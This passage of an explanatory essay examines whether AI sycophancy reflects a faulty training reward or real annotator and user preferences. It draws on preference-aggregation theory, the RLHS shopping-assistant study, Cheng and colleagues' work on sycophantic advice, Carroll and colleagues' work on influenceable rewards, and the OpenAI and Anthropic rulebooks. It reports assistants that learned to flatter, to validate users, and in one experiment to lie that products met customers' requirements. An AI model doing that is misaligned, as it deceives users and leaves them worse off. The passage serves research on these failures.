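| Gushing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The kind answer has the highest average, so the preference model ranks it first, the frank one second and the gushing one last. Neither group ranks them this way, and 60% of annotators prefer the frank answer to either of the others. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the kind answer about 0.31 above the frank one, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer the kind answer, but only 40% do.

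The kind answer comes first only because it is also compared with the gushing one, which it beats every time. Without the gushing answer, the frank answer would have come first. With $\beta = 5$, training on the scores from all three answers multiplies the odds of a kind answer over a frank one by 4.6, while training on direct comparisons between those two would divide the odds by 7.6. The assistant has learned to flatter from a faulty reward if the standard is what most annotators prefer in a direct comparison, but it has done nothing wrong by the pooled score, even though both standards measure the same annotators' approval.

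Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If annotators who judge by accuracy claimed to prefer the gushing answer to the kind one, the kind answer's average would fall to 40% and the frank answer would win. Few crowdworkers are likely to work this out, but an organized group might.

These distortions have limits. Most preference data contain only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the majority's choice always gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden context only adds the same kind of independent random noise to every answer, preference training ranks answers by their average value to annotators. The distortions come from systematic differences, such as those between people who want criticism and people who want encouragement.

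Even with only two answers, comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses. Suppose half of the annotators would gain three units of benefit from getting the second answer instead of the first, and the other half would lose one unit. On average the second answer is better by one unit. If the gain were one unit and the loss three, it would be worse by one unit. The annotators split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only their comparisons can distinguish them.

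In another example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from families with high incomes. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a few seconds but deprives a minority of information they need to pay for college. Praising business plans could similarly please most users and harm a few, if most people who ask are daydreaming and a few are about to quit their jobs.

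HH-RLHF's annotators judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer on 52.4% of these prompts, and the model trained only on harmlessness did so on 3.7%. The model trained on both did so on 25.1%, which matches neither instruction.

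Their remedy is to train a preference model that returns a range of scores for each answer. A wide range may mean that annotators are using different criteria. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, so that it had to satisfy both criteria to do well, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer on only 13.4% of the prompts. The same method might show that annotators are divided over weak poems, but it could not determine whether the critics or the encouragers were using the intended criterion. Scoring near the bottom of the range is also a choice, and for a poem it might favor bland answers that nobody dislikes.

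### Is a taste for agreement an error or a preference?

Suppose all annotators use the same criterion and reliably prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. They may want agreement, or they may want the truth but be swayed by flattery. A developer who means to give annotators what they want needs to know which of these is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone can't answer this kind of question. They describe a person by two things, a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every situation:

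$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy. Under the argument's generous assumption, the observer knows the policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so collecting more data can't help.

Every reward fits every policy, given a suitable planner. A person who always chooses flattery might want flattery and pursue it perfectly, want nothing and choose flattery by rote, or hate flattery and have a planner that always picks what they want least. Each description correctly predicts every choice, although all three are absurd as descriptions of a human being.

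Scientists usually deal with such absurdities by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding one short step to any such program makes it produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd explanations are nearly that simple, because a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for any of them. Simplicity therefore can't rule them out. It also can't separate a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the wants and the way of pursuing them, since the reversal takes very little code.

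They also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. This is the weakest step, and they support it with informal arguments. If human choices come from wants and biases, the shortest program for the choices may be one that represents those wants and biases. A sensible explanation might then be among the simplest, even though it contains information that the list of choices doesn't.

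The dispute about flattery doesn't depend on that conjecture, because both competing explanations are sensible. In the poem example, the annotators' choices gave agreement a reward gap of 0.20. The table shows two ways to split that gap into a want and a bias, again with $\beta = 5$.

| Explanation | What the annotator wants | Effect of flattery on the choice | Agreeing answer chosen | Agreement after ideal training on what the annotator wants |
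|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants agreement | Agreement, by 0.20 | None | 55% | 54% |
| Wants truth, swayed by flattery | Frankness, by 1.00 | 1.20 toward agreement | 55% | 0.3% |

The assistant that agrees 54% of the time has not failed if annotators want agreement, but if they want the truth and are swayed by flattery, it agrees far too often and the training reward is at fault. The annotators' choices are the same in both rows. The figures in the second row are also arbitrary, since a value of 2.00 for wanting frankness and 2.20 for bias would fit the choices equally well.

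A more detailed analysis of annotators' choices would not show which reward was intended. Sharma and colleagues' regression on HH-RLHF gave positive weights to both truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, but a weight doesn't show whether annotators wanted a feature or were misled by it. Counting agreement as a bias and truthfulness as something annotators wanted is the analyst's decision.

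If simplicity favors either explanation, it favors "wants agreement", which needs no separate bias. Many people would reject that conclusion about themselves, especially after discovering that they had paid for bad advice because it was flattering. Armstrong and Mindermann think we routinely make such judgements about other people's mistakes by relying on shared *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They argue that an AI system would need these assumptions too, and couldn't learn them from observing choices alone.

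The same division appears in discussions of preference data. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of the preference model to learn it. Elsewhere they describe a preference for agreement as annotator bias and attribute sycophancy to imperfections in human feedback. The two descriptions are compatible, since a preference model can accurately learn mistaken preferences. But the second again relies on a standard that did not come from the annotators.

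The practical advice also differs. Shapira and colleagues take their analysis to support replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by AI models. That makes sense if the annotators erred, but if their approval was the intended reward, replacing their feedback would abandon that goal to reduce sycophancy.

### What better-informed judges could settle

The natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to give annotators the facts, time to check and perhaps expert advice, and see whether they still prefer agreement. If they don't, they probably wanted the truth but couldn't recognize it. If a well-informed annotator still prefers to be told that the poem is ready for publication, that may be what the annotator wants.

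An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows both the appeal and the limits of this reply. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. In practice, we could learn more about her goal by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Similarly, we could learn more about what annotators want by watching what they approve when they have an answer key.

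For factual errors, the reply is convincing. In the earlier study of misconceptions, crowdworkers without internet access chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. We would expect this if they wanted correct answers but couldn't always identify them. If they simply wanted agreement, the difficulty of recognizing a misconception shouldn't have affected their choices. Repeating the study with crowdworkers who can consult a reliable reference work would test this directly.

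The reply still assumes something the choices themselves don't show, that people's informed choices are closer to what they want than their uninformed ones. A skeptic could say that annotators want agreement and pick the correct answer only because they would be embarrassed to contradict an answer key. Almost nobody would believe this about arithmetic, which shows how widely people share the assumption. For questions of that kind, the assumption seems safe to build into training.

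The assumption is less secure when the help includes persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Their later answers might have been corrections, or the experimenter might have talked them into a new view. The same two explanations are possible when an annotator changes their mind after reading an editor's essay on the dangers of false praise.

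In the poem example, giving annotators more information leaves much of the question open. An annotator who learns that the poem is weak can still think that a beginner deserves encouragement, and no further fact would show this to be a mistake. Experts may know more about poems, but they also bring their own criteria. Even the three researchers who labeled inappropriate agreement, colleagues working from shared definitions, could not resolve all their disagreements.

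Experts can also disagree with annotators about what a good answer is. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose helpful, honest answers and asked crowdworkers to compare them with the model's answers. The crowdworkers preferred the model's about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this figure, and the model may have written better answers. But a developer who treated either group as the authority on quality would have to say that the other was often wrong.

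Annotators are paid to follow an instruction, so a choice that violates it is an error even if the annotator is happy with it. For example, someone told to choose the more honest answer should not choose one that endorses a falsehood. This identifies errors without guessing what anyone wants, but only where the instruction settles the choice. "Choose the more helpful answer" leaves the annotator to decide which response to the weak poem is better. A more detailed instruction could settle that, but the reference reward would then be the developer's rules, and annotators would only be applying them.

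If the developer uses experts instead, the verdict depends on which ones. In the poem example, the magazine editors and teachers of beginners' writing classes can both recognize a weak poem, but they would give the developer different rewards. Training on the editors' judgement would almost eliminate agreement. The teachers might prefer the encouraging answer half the time, in which case training on their judgement would leave agreement at its starting rate of 30%.

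## Users' judgement as the reference reward, now and later

An annotator who picks the enthusiastic answer about peeling oranges doesn't lose a salary if the business fails. The user might, and the user also knows things that an annotator can only guess, such as how much money is in the bank. That makes the user's own judgement an attractive candidate for the intended reward. But "what the user wants" can mean at least four things:

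- The user likes the answer now. On the afternoon of the pitch, "bold and exciting" earns a thumbs-up.
- The user endorses the answer after seeing the outcome. A year later, the user knows how the business went and rates the same answer again. This is a hindsight rating.
- The user fares well. The advice left the user better off, whatever the user thinks of it.
- The assistant respected the user's earlier wishes. Perhaps the user had asked it, months before, to be blunt about business ideas.

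The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's April 2025 update rewarded responses that users liked. The other three are harder to measure, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting another. For example, someone who quit a job on bad advice and got lucky may endorse the advice later, and someone who overpaid may never find out.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

The experiment closest to a true retraining test compares users' immediate judgements with their judgements in hindsight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The assistant had a table of every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. One version of the assistant learned from judgements customers gave straight after the conversation.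 The other learned from judgements they gave after deciding whether to buy and finding out how the purchase had turned out. Both versions had the same starting model, training method and kind of scenario.

Liang and colleagues also scored how well customers really did, a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

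Their explanation of why the timing matters is that an immediate rating depends on a prediction, and the assistant can influence the prediction. In simplified notation, the two ratings measure

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state (whether the television has 8K), and $U$ is the customer's eventual benefit. The customer's beliefs $b$ depend on $z$, their state of mind after the conversation. The beliefs $P$ are those of a simulator that works out what happens after the purchase without seeing the conversation.

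Suppose no television in the shop has 8K. If the assistant says so, the customer leaves and the benefit is 0. If it lies that the cheapest model has 8K, the customer becomes 90% sure and expects a benefit of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so the lie gets the higher immediate rating. The real benefit is −1, so the truth gets the higher rating after the outcome. Even if the simulator wrongly reports 8K in 30% of cases, the lie earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is still worse than 0. The simulator's error rate stays the same even if a more convincing lie makes the customer more than 90% sure.

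The training results matched this prediction. In one set of runs, training on immediate feedback raised simulated customers' satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while their true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight raised true utility to 0.18. True utility still reached 0.12 when the simulator was the assistant's own small model instead of one ten times its size. In a sample conversation where none of the televisions had 8K, the assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two did, while the one trained on hindsight admitted that none did. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

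Liang and colleagues then tested two finished assistants on 200 people, about 100 for each. Participants received a requirement, chose which questions to ask and read answers that the assistants had generated beforehand. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return it, and the regret rate is the share who did. The last column of the table applies the retraining test with each measure in turn as the reference.

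| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings | Verdict on the assistant trained on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 | No failure |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 | Reward at fault |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 | Reward at fault |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% | Reward at fault |

The difference of 0.05 in the first row is far smaller than its standard error of about 0.14. Judged by liking alone, the two assistants are equally good, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Lack of ability can't explain the poor outcome, because that assistant had access to the correct features. Judging by the users' earlier wishes leads to the same verdict as judging by hindsight or true utility, since participants had their requirement before they started shopping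 and many ended up with a product that didn't meet it.

With true utility as the reference reward, the second run was only an approximate test, because it trained on hindsight ratings instead of utility itself. This matters little here, because if a stand-in for the reference reward removes most of a failure, the original reward was probably at fault. If the failure had persisted, it would have been hard to tell whether the assistant had learned the wrong goal or the stand-in was poor.

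The same caution applies to the raters, because no humans gave ratings during training. A larger Llama model simulated both the customers and the outcomes, so the assistants learned from one model's predictions of what a disappointed shopper would say. Real people rated only the trained assistants. Their ratings fell by more than a point once they knew the outcome, which suggests that the simulation reflected real reactions to some extent, at least for requirements as clear as "must have 8K".

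False claims about televisions are also not quite sycophancy, because the assistant told customers what they hoped to hear about the goods, not what they already believed or wanted to believe about themselves. Liang and colleagues ran a separate sycophancy benchmark, which measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. The starting model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. The drop with hindsight ratings is encouraging, but it is only about 3%. Accuracy on tests for made-up facts improved more, from 0.44 to 0.50. Training covered only shopping, so these figures measure how far honesty about products spread to other subjects, not what would happen if users gave hindsight ratings on flattery itself.

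Even in the shop, hindsight ratings can miss advice that wrongly discourages a purchase. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a customer who was talked out of a good television would have had no reason to complain. Similarly, users who drop a good business plan after a discouraging answer rarely learn what they missed, whereas those who follow bad encouragement eventually see the results. Training on hindsight ratings could therefore make an assistant too negative, and this would not show up in the ratings.

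The user also has to wait long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if people rate two answers after watching the consequences for $N$ steps, the difference in benefit they have seen is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference, where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible benefit per step and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a benefit between 0 and 1 at each step, two answers can differ by at most 10 in total. The possible error is 9 at $N = 0$, about 1.1 after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. For a television, 50 steps may pass in an evening. For someone who resigned to peel oranges they may take years, and a simulator would have to foresee those years correctly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause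 and effect. Their proof also assumes that the person who rates the outcome still wants what the person who asked for advice wanted.

### The people the user is in conflict with

A shopper eventually finds out whether the television has 8K, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never get such a clear answer, and the outcome also affects another person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues provide the main evidence on such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, then ran three experiments on how such endorsement affects people.

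News reports disagree on whether the models affirmed users 49% or 49 percentage points more often than people did. The paper's wording is "49% more often than humans", but its data show that the figure must be percentage points. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%, which is 48 points higher. A 48% increase would have brought the rate only to 58%. On posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the community, and a 51% increase on zero would still be zero. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49, which is probably where the headline number comes from.

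These rates need some care. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) define the endorsement rate as

$$\frac{\text{answers that explicitly affirm the action}}{\text{answers that explicitly affirm it}+\text{answers that explicitly do not}}$$

The 87% excludes answers that took no explicit side. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 general requests, fewer than a third of its answers. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers counted the remaining answers in other ways. For the community's posts, they made the models choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have absolved 50% of the posters. The 51% therefore shows that the models often disagreed with the community, but it isn't enough to show that they leaned toward the user. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

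The experiments involved 2,405 people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the community had blamed the user, and read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

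After talking with the chatbot that took their side, participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read the critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one. Yet participants in the live chats rated the supportive chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

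If the reference reward is how much users like a chatbot, the supportive chatbot is the better product. Training on these participants' ratings would reward it, and an assistant that learned to take the user's side would pass the retraining test. The participants might not have described their preference as liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of those who used the supportive chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical one. In one of the imagined dilemmas, telling participants that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

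It is less certain how much of the effect came from flattery, because the flattering chatbot was compared only with one that told people they were in the wrong. The gap between the two combines the influence of support with the influence of blame. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral answers as support. In the live chats, the researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

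In a later paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral chatbot. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The measures differ from those in the *Science* paper, since people can become surer of themselves without blaming anyone else. Still, the result suggests that some of the difference in the *Science* paper came from the critical chatbot making people more contrite.

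Whatever the size of the effect, the other person in the quarrel has no say in the ratings. The supportive chatbot also raised that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical one did. Delaying the ratings until the outcome is known still leaves the other person out. A user who never apologizes may lose touch with a friend, never learn how much the friend minded, and become more confident in the advice. Even a perfect measure of how the user fares would miss some of the harm, because the user may be better off without the friendship even if the friend isn't.

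The omission is easiest to see when both people use the same assistant. *When the market asks no price* reports that models tested on the *ELEPHANT* benchmark affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases. Two sisters who have fallen out could each describe the argument, hear that she was right, and click thumbs-up, and neither would apologize. There is no failure if the standard is what either sister likes, but the reward is at fault under a standard that gives weight to both of them, because it scores each answer separately and ignores their combined effect.

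A developer could try to collect the other side's ratings too, but the other person didn't ask for the advice and usually doesn't know it exists. They would also have their own reasons for wanting the user to apologize. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but a developer who adopts it is no longer using the user's judgement as the reference reward, because they are weighing it against other people's.

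### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Leaving other people aside, the user's own judgement may still fail to settle what training should have rewarded, because talking to the assistant can change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a precise form. They let a person's standard for judging events depend on a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy, meaning no way for the assistant to behave, is best by every standard the person could come to have:

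$$\nexists\,\pi\ \ \text{such that}\ \ \forall\theta\in\Theta:\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The sum is over the rewards at $H$ steps, and $R_\theta$ is the reward according to a person in state $\theta$. Within each sum $\theta$ stays fixed, so the same standard applies to the whole history.

Their example is Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the assistant can show him one, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his old self. The old Bob values each conspiracy theory at −100 and the believer values it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to both and there are ten steps, an assistant that always shows Bob conspiracy theories scores −1,000 by his old standard and +1,000 by his new one. An assistant that never shows them scores 0 by both. The best policy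 therefore depends on which standard is used, which makes the situation ambiguous.

Someone has to choose which of Bob's standards counts. Better information about his preferences would not help, because the example already assumes that the assistant knows them perfectly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. The third column of the table shows what the assistant would do over the ten steps under each one, if Bob starts as his old self.

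| Objective | Whose standard judges each step | Result for Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Shows conspiracy theories (−100 + 9 × 100 = 800) | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Shows conspiracy theories (10 × 100 = 1,000) | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | Does nothing | Locks in the starting standard, good or bad |
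| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the assistant | Does nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, provided the assistant doesn't alter how his standards develop | Does nothing | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is, looking one step ahead | Does nothing | Misses later harm and limits what the assistant can do |
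| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Designers must defend the choice, and the assistant may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard Bob could have must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Does nothing | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Five of the eight leave Bob alone, which most people would call the right answer, but they fail in other cases. If Bob had started as a believer, the initial-reward assistant would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he lost interest. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. By the standard of his starting ambition, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

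An objective that allows influence can reward the wrong kind. A myopic assistant leaves Bob alone only because it would lose 100 points on the first conspiracy theory, and it would still serve clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harm mainly by permitting very little influence, so they tend to rule out help as well, such as teaching a student who would like to be taught.

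We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is welcome. If the example were about morning runs instead of conspiracy theories, with a reluctant beginner valuing them at −100 and a convert at +100, the arithmetic would be the same, yet many people would thank the assistant for its persistence. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that retelling an example with the same mathematics can reverse our view of whether the influence was welcome.

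The four meanings of "what the user wants" correspond roughly to four of these objectives. Liking is the myopic reward if the assistant considers one conversation at a time, and the real-time reward if it plans over many. A hindsight rating is a final reward, respecting earlier wishes is an initial reward, and faring well is a privileged reward, since somebody has to decide what counts as faring well. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference training can also resemble the final reward, because annotators judge an answer after it has influenced them. They see sycophancy as one possible result, since flattery can win annotators over.

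Hindsight worked in the shopping experiment because the conversation could change only what customers believed. They needed 8K both before and after they talked to the assistant, so they judged the purchase by the same standard when they were hopeful as when they were disappointed. When a conversation also changes what people value, waiting for the outcome means relying on a judgement based on values that the assistant helped to shape.

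### A user who comes to enjoy constant validation

Suppose a user wants honest criticism, and the assistant validates everything they say. At first the user rates each validating answer −1 and a frank one 0. After three such conversations the user has come to enjoy validation and rates each later validating answer +1. Over ten conversations, constant validation earns −3 + 7 = 4 by the standards the user holds at the time. It earns −10 by the user's original standard and 10 by the final one, so judging in hindsight gives validation the highest of the three scores.

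An assistant that had learned to validate would therefore show no failure by the user's final standard, although its reward would be at fault by the original standard. An assistant retrained to be frank would never lead this user to prefer validation, so the user would still prefer frankness when rating it after ten conversations. Each assistant could end up with a user who approves of it. If the developer compared only those final ratings, the test would not reveal a fault in either reward.

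Ibrahim and colleagues provide some evidence of how real users respond to sycophancy over time. For three weeks, about 1,000 Americans discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, in 12 sessions each, while others used no chatbot. The suggested topics involved doubtful decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where validation could do harm. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it than users of the neutral one did, and the difference grew over the sessions. They were also nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap between their willingness to do each was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

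Their satisfaction with their real social life was lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that this was because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. The chatbots made no difference to participants' emotional well-being. So, judged by how users fared, the harm was small and appeared in one measure but not another. The results also don't show that anyone's values changed, because participants reported feelings and inclinations, and the researchers did not ask whether they now thought that good advice should agree with them.

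Another of the experiments raises doubts about the imagined user's starting point. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people short conversations with all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Users like these would already favor validation in their first rating, before the assistant had done anything to create a taste for it, and an assistant that respected that initial preference would lock it in.

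However, when people in a separate experiment were asked what they wanted before any conversation, they considered emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more important from someone close to them than from an AI system. What people say they want from an assistant can thus differ from what they choose a few minutes later, too soon for any slow change in their values.

A growing taste for validation may not always be a change for the worse. A user who at first demands harsh criticism of everything they write may be unreasonably hard on themselves, and if they learn to accept encouragement, their later judgement may be better. But a user who can no longer bear to hear an objection could give the same ratings as one who has recovered some confidence. Telling them apart would require looking at the rest of their lives and deciding what counts as an improvement.

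ParetoUD partly solves this problem, because the user's earlier and later selves agree about many things. Both want the arithmetic in the business plan to be correct, and both would rather know that postage costs more than the product. An assistant can safely help with those things without choosing between the two selves. But they disagree about what it should say when the user asks whether the plan is brilliant, so it has to favor one of them when it answers.

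The obvious remedy, asking the user in advance, can fail in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A user could likewise tell an assistant to keep pointing out mistakes even if later told to stop. When the user does tell it to stop, both instructions come from the same person, whose wishes alone don't determine which one the assistant should follow.

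## The developer's written rules as the reference reward

Alice's wishes alone don't settle whether her assistant should order the fast food, but the company that trains the assistant can decide such cases in advance and publish its decision. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's public rules for its models, a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict. On a plain reading, this means the assistant should order the fast food.

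On this proposal, the intended reward is set by the developer's published rules for how its model should behave. Training should have favored the answers that best fit those rules, whether or not annotators chose them or users enjoyed them. It is natural to call this reward "intended", because the developer designs the training reward and the rules are its own account of what it wants. Written rules can also cover tone, which a reward for accuracy doesn't settle, and the interests of people outside the conversation, which users' ratings don't measure.

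A developer's written rules describe how its models should behave, and the models may not always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from what the company intended. The rules can be used in the retraining test because a model can fail to meet its developer's own standard.

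### What the rules ask for

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

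On its own, that value could excuse a lot of flattery, since encouragement may be what matters to someone who sends in a first poem. But under another rule, the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that it should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. The model can therefore give a one-sided answer to a user who writes "make the best case for publishing this poem", but it should not do so just because a user sounds hopeful.

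The new edition also covers users who want one thing now and may want another later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against optimizing for immediate approval and against the model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism. In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. The Spec leaves the user to decide whether to send the email, whereas hindsight ratings reward an assistant for predicting the regret correctly.

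OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery well before this. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes the February 2025 edition, in which OpenAI wanted its models to act like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In the same edition, OpenAI also asked for the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question.

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people, tell even white lies, or encourage a kind of reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude may choose what to emphasize and put it kindly, as long as it doesn't leave a false impression. This standard of honesty is stricter than ordinary good manners, and Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical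 Framework*, accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely.

Anthropic's announcement of the constitution says the document should help with difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. It does help when a user wishes they had made their father see a doctor sooner. Claude shouldn't reply that nothing could have been done if that is false, but it can offer condolences without bringing up survival statistics yet. A reward for accuracy gave Claude no reason to hold the statistics back.

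### One answer under two sets of rules

The two companies agree about the clearest cases of sycophancy but disagree about some similar ones. The table applies both documents to three answers. The verdicts are interpretations, and neither company has ruled on these cases.

| Answer | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a hopeful poet that a weak poem is ready for publication | Fails: the poet never asked for a one-sided view | Fails: the praise is false |
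| Opens with "What a thoughtful question!" because this user enjoys compliments, though the question is ordinary | Could pass as a matter of style | Fails: it is a white lie |
| Lists only the poem's strengths, because the company behind a writing app instructed the model to | Could pass as following an explicit instruction | Fails if it leaves the poet with a false impression |

The two documents differ in the second row because they treat style differently. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, and Newsroom America reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. If an opening compliment counts as style, a user who likes compliments should get them, but if it counts as a claim about the question, OpenAI's rule on objectivity applies and the two documents agree. A reward for accuracy had no effect on compliments that mislead nobody. The companies can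 use written rules to decide whether a model should give such compliments, although they may decide differently.

The third row depends on who may change a default. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI says it gives these developers broad latitude because it expects overly restrictive products to lose out to competitors. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new edition. A writing app could therefore probably switch off criticism. Anthropic also lets businesses restrict what Claude talks about, but Claude should still avoid deceiving the user, so it might have to tell the poet that it can't give a full critique.

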